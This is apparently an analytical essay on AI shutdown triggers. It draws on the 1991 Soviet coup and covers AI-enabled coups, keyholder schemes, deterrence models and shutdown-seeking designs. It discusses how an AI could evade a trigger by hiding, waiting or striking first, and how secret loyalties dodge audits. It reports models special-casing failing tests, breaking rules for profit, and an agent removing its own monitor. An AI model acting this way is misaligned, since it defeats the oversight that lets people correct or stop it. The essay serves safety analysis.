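Soviet leaders could authorize a nuclear launch from a portable terminal code-named Cheget, usually called the nuclear briefcase. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff were believed to have terminals too. When hard-line officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they cut him off from his terminal. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony about this from a book by the prosecutors who investigated the coup.

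Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. The officers on duty with his briefcase worked in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his residence. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, they lost every connection except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, where someone told them there had been a breakdown. Soon after five o'clock the exchange stopped answering.

General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer that the lines were supposed to be down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew. The officers were meant to obey only the president, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran his telephone lines and controlled the gate. Their commander was staying at a military resort without a telephone, radio or television in his quarters. He learned of the takeover the next morning, when a border guard gave him a transistor radio.

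In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal. His staff told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then he had heard about the takeover on the radio and guessed that it was the real cause. A superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. The crew had left the residence by two o'clock, and they erased the terminal's memory, which made it useless.

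Witnesses disagree about how disconnecting the president's terminal affected the Soviet arsenal. Boldyrev testified that it disabled the whole command system, but Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said the General Staff could still retaliate without presidential authorization. The prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the top generals and the KGB controlled the weapons, and The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* calls the briefcase "nonessential". Boldyrev may have been describing the normal procedure and Maslyukov an emergency one. The Soviet government had built Perimeter in case its leaders died, so it is unlikely to have let the loss of one cable prevent it from retaliating.

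The plotters held at least one of the other two briefcases, because the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was part of the coup. Tsypkin writes that Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, who held the other, also supported it. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) said in a correction that week that nobody had established this, and Gorbachev denied it. If Tsypkin is right, a rule that required only two of the three briefcases for a launch would have given the plotters control of the arsenal.

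According to Tsypkin's sources, the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the two remaining briefcases. Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers were strong and the weakness was political, because the officers guarding the briefcase were so used to fearing the KGB that they let it cut off their president.

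Gorbachev's staff were less confident in the barriers. One aide told the Los Angeles Times (1991) in September that the plotters had included the head of the KGB, "who was supposed to be watching all the others". The aide thought the only reason they hadn't launched missiles was that they weren't mad enough. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Senator Sam Nunn discussed the weapons with Gorbachev on September 2 and was not reassured either. Gorbachev appointed a commission that was expected to study the American permissive action links.

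Boris Yeltsin later split up the KGB. By 2004 the presidential guard service, which answered only to the president, also ran the president's communications. This made it harder for conspirators to cut off the president's communications, but also gave him more power over the people who were supposed to check him.

The team that manages employee accounts might be an AI company's equivalent of the KGB's telephone exchange. A safety director may have sole authority to stop a model, but an administrator who suspends the director's login can remove that power and call it a technical fault. The company could treat the director's unexplained silence as a reason to stop the model. A plotter could then cause a shutdown by disconnecting the director, but could not keep a dangerous model running that way.

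### Coups that need fewer people

The plotters of 1991 could not count on the commanders whose cooperation they needed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a few leaders might be able to take over a country with little human help.

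Davidson and colleagues name three main dangers. A government or company might build AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader rather than to the law. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until that person needs them. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at things like hacking, strategy or weapons design.

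Control of a shutdown trigger could help with the last of these. Suppose an official shuts down every leading model during a disputed election, citing an alarm that nobody else can check, but exempts a model run by the security services as essential to national defence. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties would lose their AI systems, while the official's allies kept theirs. Shutting down the other models would have much the same effect as building a better AI than anyone else.

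A secret loyalty in the model could hide the exemption. The trigger might trip normally when engineers tested it, but the model might help one executive disable it. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers foreign governments the most likely to tamper with AI models in this way, but says executives need particular scrutiny because a sudden jump in AI abilities could expose them to unprecedented temptation or pressure. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that tests limited to questioning a model rarely detected a secret loyalty, while checks of its training data did much better.

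No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the argument depends on how much human work AI can replace. Recent models have strengthened the argument somewhat. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. A small group with a model as good at hacking as Mythos might not need an official's authority over a rival's trigger, because the group could break into the monitor and make it falsely report an escape.

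In the data center, a plotter who exempted a model from the trigger would remove the safeguard against the model as well as against the plot. One reply to Davidson and colleagues' *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. Other readers replied that a takeover by people might be far less bad than a takeover by AI, which would make preventing coups a lower priority. That comparison may be right, but a coup attempt could also lead to an AI takeover.

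Political leaders could also use the fear of coups to gain control. One reply warned that they might "mitigate" the danger by appointing allies to supervise AI companies, and those allies would probably hold the keys to any shutdown system. Davidson and colleagues want governments and companies to share access to powerful AI among several parties and to check models for secret loyalties. Shutdown keys need to be shared too, because spreading access to the models would do little good if one office could switch them all off.

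### Five keyholders

Several people can share the power if each holds a key and some of them must agree to use it. Suppose five people hold keys, and any three can restart a model after the trigger shuts it down. Each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, which here includes giving in to bribes or threats, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed.

If the keyholders are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

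10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12 percent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of them are corrupt, and the 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five.

A restart also fails if at least three keyholders are unreachable, because only two or fewer are left. The chance of that is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

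or 0.86 percent. Three of five is therefore much better in both respects than a single keyholder, who is corrupt 5 percent of the time and unreachable 10 percent of the time.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupt to act | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
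| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

The best rule depends on whether the keys stop the model or restart it. For an emergency stop, it makes sense to let any one of five keyholders act alone, because somebody will almost certainly be available. There is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five would misuse this power, but the others can limit the damage by restarting the model. If a restart required all five, somebody would be unreachable 41 percent of the time, and one corrupt keyholder could demand a bribe to sign.

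Requiring three of five keyholders to approve a restart is a good compromise, because three would have to be corrupt to force a restart or to block one. Under a four-of-five rule, two corrupt keyholders could block a restart, and the chance of having at least two is 2.3 percent. An override that must work within seconds is harder to arrange, since nobody can assemble three people that fast. It is usually safer to let the model stop and then ask the keyholders to restart it.

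### When the keyholders share an employer

These figures change a lot if all five keyholders work for the same company. A chief executive who wants a model back online before a product launch can threaten to fire all of them at once.

Suppose each of the five keyholders still has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, but 2 of those 5 percentage points come from pressure by the employer that works on everyone. In 2 percent of cases, all five give in together. Those cases account for nearly all of the chance of a corrupt majority, which is now slightly over 2 percent, about 17 times the 0.12 percent calculated for independent keyholders.

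Adding more keyholders from the same company barely helps. Even if 51 of 100 had to agree, the chance would still be about 2 percent.

Spreading the keys among different employers helps much more. If only two of the five keyholders work for the company, it can force both to sign but still needs one of the other three. Assuming those three are independent, the chance of a corrupt majority falls to about 0.35 percent. A company should therefore control no more than two of the five keys.

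Keyholders who share an employer are also more likely to be unreachable at the same time. Suppose each of the five is unreachable 10 percent of the time. If 1 percentage point of that comes from company login failures that lock out all five at once, the chance of a failed restart roughly doubles, from 0.86 to 1.6 percent.

People in one organization can also pick up the same bad habits without any order from above. In 2014 the Air Force found that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and by the end of its investigations it had decertified 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Cheating on an exam is very different from misusing a weapon, but anyone who had assumed that each officer decided independently whether to cheat would have thought a scandal of this size almost impossible.

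Even honest keyholders can all make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty evidence, just as monitors can when they read the same bad log, so at least one keyholder should have a separate source of evidence.

### Separate jobs, outside custodians and exemptions that expire

A company can also have one person override the trigger and another reset it. Someone who has declared an alarm false has a reason to defend that decision, and may be reluctant to look for signs of real danger before a restart. A second person has less reason to defend it, but separating the roles does little if both people report to a manager whose release is behind schedule.

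Separating the jobs can also leave people without information they need. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the tests resumed before its leaders knew about the agents' message board. The person who approves a restart should therefore receive everything the investigators found, not just a note that the problem is fixed, and confirm having read it.

Logs that insiders can't alter make it riskier to misuse any of these powers. In a common design, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. If an executive deletes the record of an exemption, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite all the later entries too, so an outside organization should receive a copy of each fingerprint as soon as the company creates it.

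Such a log shows only what someone wrote, which may be false. Boldyrev's division knew to the minute when the president's terminal went down, but it was falsely told that a rock slide was the cause. An insider could likewise log an exemption as maintenance. Somebody outside the insider's team has to read the entries and question suspicious ones, such as two weeks of maintenance on a model that was running at full speed.

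An outside custodian could hold some of the keys, but it may have its own aims. A government might refuse a restart to punish a company, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how bad relations between a government and an AI company can become. The AI Kill Switch Act would require only consulting other officials, which is a weaker check than requiring their signatures.

A company may also have too much influence over its custodian. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power, lobby against restraints on AI, and perhaps use their own systems to sway public opinion. It cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

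The five restart keys could go to two company employees, a government regulator, an independent safety organization and a retired judge. Neither the company nor the government alone could then restart the model or keep it off. The model's owner would have to accept slower restarts, and the three outsiders would need enough technical help to understand what they were signing.

Exemptions should expire on their own, as bypasses do in a well-run chemical plant. Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander's authority ended when he could reach the president, but the policy of delegating authority had no built-in end. According to Feaver and Geers, some commanders had the power to launch nuclear weapons for about two decades, from Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, and the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it only in 1976.

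An AI company could let one engineer suspend the trigger for an hour of repairs and require three of the five keyholders to approve anything longer. Each extension should need new signatures and a new reason, so that a favored model can't stay exempt because of one forgotten approval. The trigger would come back on unless somebody could show why it should stay off, so uncertain cases would default to safety, as they do under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

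## Whether the threat of shutdown would deter an AI

An armed trigger can limit the damage an AI does whether or not the AI cares about being shut down. To deter it as well, the trigger has to make behaving the better choice for the AI.

### When the threat is big enough

Suppose an AI gains G by misbehaving and loses L if the trigger shuts it down. The trigger fires with probability d if the AI misbehaves and with probability f if it behaves, so f is the chance of a false trip. An AI that misbehaves can expect G − dL, and one that behaves can expect −fL. Behaving is better when

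−fL > G − dL,

which is the same as

(d − f)L > G.

The left side is what the threat is worth. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) applies the same condition to thieves who face a court that makes mistakes.

Suppose the AI would lose L = 100 if it were shut down and gain G = 30 by misbehaving, in whatever units it values. If the trigger fires 90 percent of the time when the AI misbehaves and 10 percent of the time when it behaves, misbehaving adds (0.9 − 0.1) × 100 = 80 to its expected loss. That is well above the gain of 30, so the threat deters it. But if the AI can disable the trigger 70 percent of the time when it misbehaves, the chance d that misbehaving leads to shutdown falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The added loss is then only 17, and the AI does better by misbehaving. In this example, deterrence fails once the AI can disable the trigger more than about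 56 percent of the time.

| Situation | d | f | Value of the threat | Deters a gain of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger works as designed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 80 | Yes |
| More sensitive threshold | 0.95 | 0.25 | 70 | Yes |
| Very frequent false trips | 0.90 | 0.65 | 25 | No |
| AI can disable the trigger 70% of the time | 0.27 | 0.10 | 17 | No |

In the formula, the AI keeps its gain even after a shutdown, as it would if it had already sent stolen passwords to someone outside. A trigger fast enough to take the gain away whenever it fires would reduce the AI's expected gain to (1 − d)G. With d at 0.9, the expected gain falls from 30 to 3, so a much smaller penalty can deter the AI.

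### Why false trips weaken the threat

A false trip interrupts useful work and punishes an AI that has done nothing wrong. An AI that is likely to be shut down anyway has less to lose by misbehaving. If the trigger fires equally often whether or not the AI misbehaves, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

A more sensitive threshold can therefore make a threat weaker. In the table, it catches more misbehavior but increases false trips by even more, so the value of the threat falls from 80 to 70.

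The effect can be large even with a very accurate monitor. The monitor in the base-rate example wrongly flagged 1 safe session in 10,000. If each flag stops only the session that caused it, f is tiny. But if any flag shuts down the whole AI, and the AI runs 10,000 sessions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63 percent. One dangerous session would raise the chance of a shutdown to nearly 100 percent, so d − f is only about 0.36 and the threat is worth 36. With 20,000 sessions it would be worth 13, and a gain of 30 would be worth the risk. Stopping one session at a time therefore helps to deter the AI and also reduces disruption.

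Rizzolli and Stanca tested the effect of such errors on 48 students in Milan. Each could take €10 from another student and, if caught, would pay a €10 fine but keep the money. When the "court" made no mistakes, 29.2 percent stole. That rose to 81.3 percent when it let half the thieves go, and to 86.5 percent when it instead fined half the honest students. The gap between the two kinds of error was wider in a second experiment, in which each student made only one decision. There, 75 percent stole when the court let thieves go and 91.7 percent when it fined honest students.

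The formula treats the two errors as equally harmful. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion, because losing your last €10 hurts more than gaining another €10 helps. When they adjusted the students' starting money to allow for this, the difference disappeared. Nobody knows whether an AI would be risk-averse in the same way, but false trips weaken the threat even if it isn't.

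### An AI with little to lose

An automatic shutdown trigger can deter an AI only if the AI minds being shut down, knows about the trigger, believes it will work and weighs the consequences before it acts.

If an AI doesn't mind being shut down, L is zero and the threat of shutdown won't deter it, even if the AI is easy to switch off. The models that stopped resisting once Google DeepMind's team clarified their instructions may be like this. Their compliance makes them easier to shut down, but it is also a reason to doubt that the threat would deter them.

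An AI with copies elsewhere may care little about being shut down. If it cares about finishing a project and its copies would do 80 percent of the remaining work without it, L falls from 100 to 20. Even the trigger that works as designed is then worth only 16. An AI that cares about its own survival instead would still have the full 100 to lose. The owner would have to know which kind of AI it had, or be able to stop all the copies at once.

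An AI that expects its owner to replace it soon also has less to lose. If there is a 70 percent chance that the company will retire it next week whatever it does, the threat falls from 80 to 24. Announcing a retirement date could therefore weaken the company's deterrent, especially in the last few days before that date. Those days would be a sensible time to watch the model most closely or to limit its access.

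### Whether today's AI systems respond to threats

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 coding tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. It cheated on 22 of them, by writing code that gave a special answer to the faulty test. Ghosh then added a single sentence to its instructions:

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
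| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| A plain rule against special-casing tests | 1 |

All four sentences reduced cheating, and Claude did no worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. But the plain rule, which contained no threat, worked best. Ghosh also told the model, falsely, that one way of running commands was unrecorded, and none of the four remaining cheats used it. Claude may have taken the notices mainly as reminders of what its developers wanted, rather than fearing a penalty. Such reminders are useful, but they might not restrain an AI that already knew its aims conflicted with its developers' aims.

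Other experiments found smaller or unexpected effects. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), when researchers told models that someone was observing their reasoning, the share of answers that admitted using a hint rose only from 20.7 to 21.8 percent, which could easily be chance. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents that learned a human auditor reviewed their group chat cheated slightly less, but they posted about their own tasks twice as often, apparently because they saw the auditor as someone to report problems to.

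A weak threat can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A regulation required the supplier to be certified, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no penalty mentioned, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B obeyed the regulation every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini obeyed 34 percent of the time and Gemma 48 percent.

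By the deterrence condition, both models were right to break the rule, since a certain saving of $2,400 outweighs an unlikely fine of the same amount. The models had started to calculate. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, because they saw it as a price. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time with or without the fine, so a threat that changes one model's behavior may not change another's.

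For the threat to deter an AI, the AI must also keep believing in the trigger as it gains experience. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) mathematically analyzes the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents thought someone would examine their transcripts, but nobody caught them during the break-in. It argues that agents who watch others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk, so the possibility of detection stops deterring them unless they sometimes see attackers get caught. This fits evidence on human crime, cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

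### Reasons to hide, wait or strike first

The main objection to threatening an AI with shutdown is that the threat gives the AI a reason to defeat the trigger, though only if it fears shutdown. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that risky behavior was common among current models facing this kind of threat.

The AI could lower d by hiding what it is doing. It could also wait until it is better at disabling the trigger. Suppose it can disable the trigger only 30 percent of the time today, so the threat is worth 53 and the AI behaves. If it expects to reach 70 percent in six months, it has a strong reason to behave perfectly until then. Its owners could not distinguish those six months of good conduct from successful deterrence.

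An AI could also strike first by disabling the trigger or the people behind it. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. It also shows that more patient agents will give up more.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how much such an AI would pay. It earns 1 unit of reward at each step of time and values a reward one step later at 99 percent of an immediate one. If it cooperates, there is still a 1 percent chance at every step that people will shut it down for good. Its expected reward from cooperating is

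1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25.

If it seizes control, it loses the current step's reward but faces no further risk, so it can expect

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99,

minus whatever the attempt costs. It would therefore pay up to 48.75 units, nearly 49 steps' worth of reward, to remove the threat. A less patient AI that valued the next step at 90 percent, and faced a 10 percent risk at each step, would pay only 3.74.

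Saklakov compares the result to a security dilemma, in which each side attacks because it fears the other will. If people think the AI is about to fight, they shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has nothing to gain by waiting. Cold War planners faced the same problem because they feared losing their missiles in a surprise attack.

The calculation assumes that an attempt always succeeds, which makes fighting look much too attractive. If failure meant permanent shutdown, this AI would need at least a 51 percent chance of success (50.25 / 99) before even an attempt with no other downside was worthwhile. But Saklakov's AI earns no more after taking control than before. A real one might gain far more computing power, and so accept much lower odds of success.

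Thorstad objects that arguments of this kind leave out the AI's other goals. Many of the things an AI might want would become impossible after a catastrophe, and an AI that cares at all about human preferences should treat a shutdown request as evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

This is a good reply for an AI that is only slightly misaligned, but it doesn't help with one that is indifferent to people, which is the case the trigger is meant for. It is also weaker for an automatic trigger than for a human request, because if most trips are false alarms, an AI can reasonably conclude that a trip is weak evidence that its behavior is dangerous.

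### Make cooperation safer for the AI

The key risk in Saklakov's calculation is that the AI will be shut down while it is cooperating, including by a false trip. An owner can reduce that risk or make ordinary shutdowns temporary. The next table extends the calculation to both changes for the patient AI, assuming that a failed attack still leads to permanent shutdown.

| Chance of shutdown per step while cooperating | Length of shutdown | Most the AI would pay to seize control | Chance of success it needs if an attempt is free |
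|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Permanent | 49 | 51% |
| 0.1% | Permanent | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 10 steps | 8 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10 steps | Nothing | No chance is high enough |

Either change removes most of the reason to strike first, and together they remove all of it. But the threat is also much weaker, because ten steps are only about a tenth of what this AI would lose in a permanent shutdown. In the earlier example, L would fall from 100 to about 10 and the threat from 80 to 8, which is enough to deter small offenses but not one that gains the AI 30.

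An owner could therefore use short, reversible stops for ordinary alarms and reserve permanent shutdown for clear evidence that the AI attacked the trigger. The first stop should come early, while the AI is still too weak to resist and before it has gained much by misbehaving. This policy works only if the owner turns the AI back on after a false alarm, because an AI that sees "temporary" stops keep becoming permanent has the same reason to resist as before.

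Rewards can help too. Suppose the owner gives the AI something worth R, such as extra computing time for a project it values, whenever the trigger has not fired. A misbehaving AI that escapes detection collects the reward as well, so the condition becomes

(d − f)(L + R) > G.

With d at 0.27 and f at 0.1, R would have to be more than 76 to deter a gain of 30, so a reward can't replace a trigger that works. Unlike a larger penalty, however, a reward makes cooperation more valuable, which gives the AI less reason to strike first. The AI would have to trust its owner to deliver the reward, and the owner would have to know what the AI values.

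### AIs that want to shut down

Some philosophers and computer scientists would remove the conflict by changing what the AI wants. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Its owners would put obstacles in the way of shutdown, so that the AI's easiest way to reach it is to do useful work for them.

For example, suppose an AI wants to be shut down and its owners worry about hacking. They could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code and promise the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. As long as the AI can't hack, it does the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down before using the new skill on anyone else.

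Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to train for, since developers can reward an AI each time it presses a button. An AI that has shut down also can't keep checking whether it has met its goal, whereas an AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them, or make more in case it miscounted.

The best-known objection is that such an AI would manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. If asked for cute pictures of animals, it might produce disturbing ones. Goldstein and Robinson suggest answering misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", which cuts computing power until the AI can do almost nothing, without fulfilling its goal of being shut down. They admit their idea doesn't solve the problem of a dangerous AI that pretends to be safe until its release. An AI that considered all its copies to be itself might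 also try to destroy the world to make sure every one of them was off.

An ordinary tripwire would backfire with a shutdown-seeking AI. Because the AI gains from a shutdown, L is negative, and the data center's relay would reward it for appearing to escape. A company could not safely guard such an AI with a trigger designed to deter other models.

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a different trigger for such an AI. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't. It runs inside two nested sandboxes with a simple off button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI capable enough to be worrying can escape it and reach the button.

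Unrestricted internet access is one such ability. The designers could create a public website that shuts the AI down after a single visit, and tell the AI its address. If an agent found a gap in its network restrictions, as an OpenAI agent did in September 2026, it would use the gap to visit the site and shut itself down. The AI would be trying to trigger this tripwire, whereas most tripwires have to catch an AI that is trying to avoid them.

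Conitzer gives an informal proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but only under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing an AI at that weaker level before they try anything more powerful.
- The AI really does escape and press the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

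The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second would fail if an AI's ability jumped suddenly. The third is doubtful because training may give an AI other goals. It might delay the shutdown to finish its work, or first help other AIs to shut down, hoping they would do the same for it.

The fourth may be the hardest. A company whose best model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop. Conitzer also worries about the opposite outcome, in which the model works for years and people come to depend on it before it reaches the button.

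Another approach is to build an AI that neither fears nor wants shutdown. Thornley considers a solution good if the AI shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't meet these criteria because it would try to get the button pressed.

Thorstad describes 2026 work in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one small game, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can add three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent in effect chooses between the short game and the long one at random, with equal odds, so it often collects less. Thorstad considers this a serious drawback, since a longer run is often worth having. The drawback may still be acceptable for a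 powerful AI with access to dangerous systems, but such an AI would have L = 0. Its owners could stop it without resistance but could not deter it with the threat of shutdown, so they would depend entirely on the trigger to limit damage.

### What to tell the AI about the trigger

An owner who wants to avoid Perimeter's mistake of secrecy still has to decide how much to reveal about the trigger. Suppose the data center's trigger stops any outgoing transfer of more than 50 gigabytes. If the owner publishes that limit, a misaligned AI can send 49 gigabytes with no extra risk, so d equals f and the threat has no deterrent effect.

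If the AI knows only that there is a limit, equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 100 gigabytes, a transfer of 49 gigabytes has a 43 percent chance of setting off the trigger. With f still at 0.1 and L at 100, the threat is worth 33, just enough to deter a gain of 30. Announcing the trigger while keeping its threshold secret can therefore deter the AI.

An AI could find a fixed threshold by sending slightly more each day. The owner can prevent this by choosing a new limit at random every morning, and by counting the total over a month so that small transfers add up. Keeping the design secret is harder when the AI writes the company's software. The agent that removed its monitor in October 2026 was working on the code that contained the monitor. A trigger should therefore work even if the AI knows everything about it except that morning's limit.

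If the threshold is secret, even an AI that intends to comply may trip the trigger with an ordinary backup, which raises f, or refuse to make backups at all. Owners can reduce this problem by publishing a list of actions that never trip the trigger, such as backups to approved machines, and keeping the threshold secret for everything else.

Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that a company announcing a shutdown trigger should not tell its models that enforcement is weak, even if this is true. Ghosh's four-word notice gave no details and worked as well as the promise of a human reviewer. The safest wording is probably a plain rule, followed by a statement that a trigger enforces it.

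The statement should also be true. If a company announced triggers that it hadn't built, an AI that tested for them and found nothing would have good reason to doubt the next warning. A company does better to have more triggers than it announces. An AI that knows about some of them can't be sure that avoiding those is enough, and the undisclosed ones can catch an AI that behaves well only where it expects to be watched.
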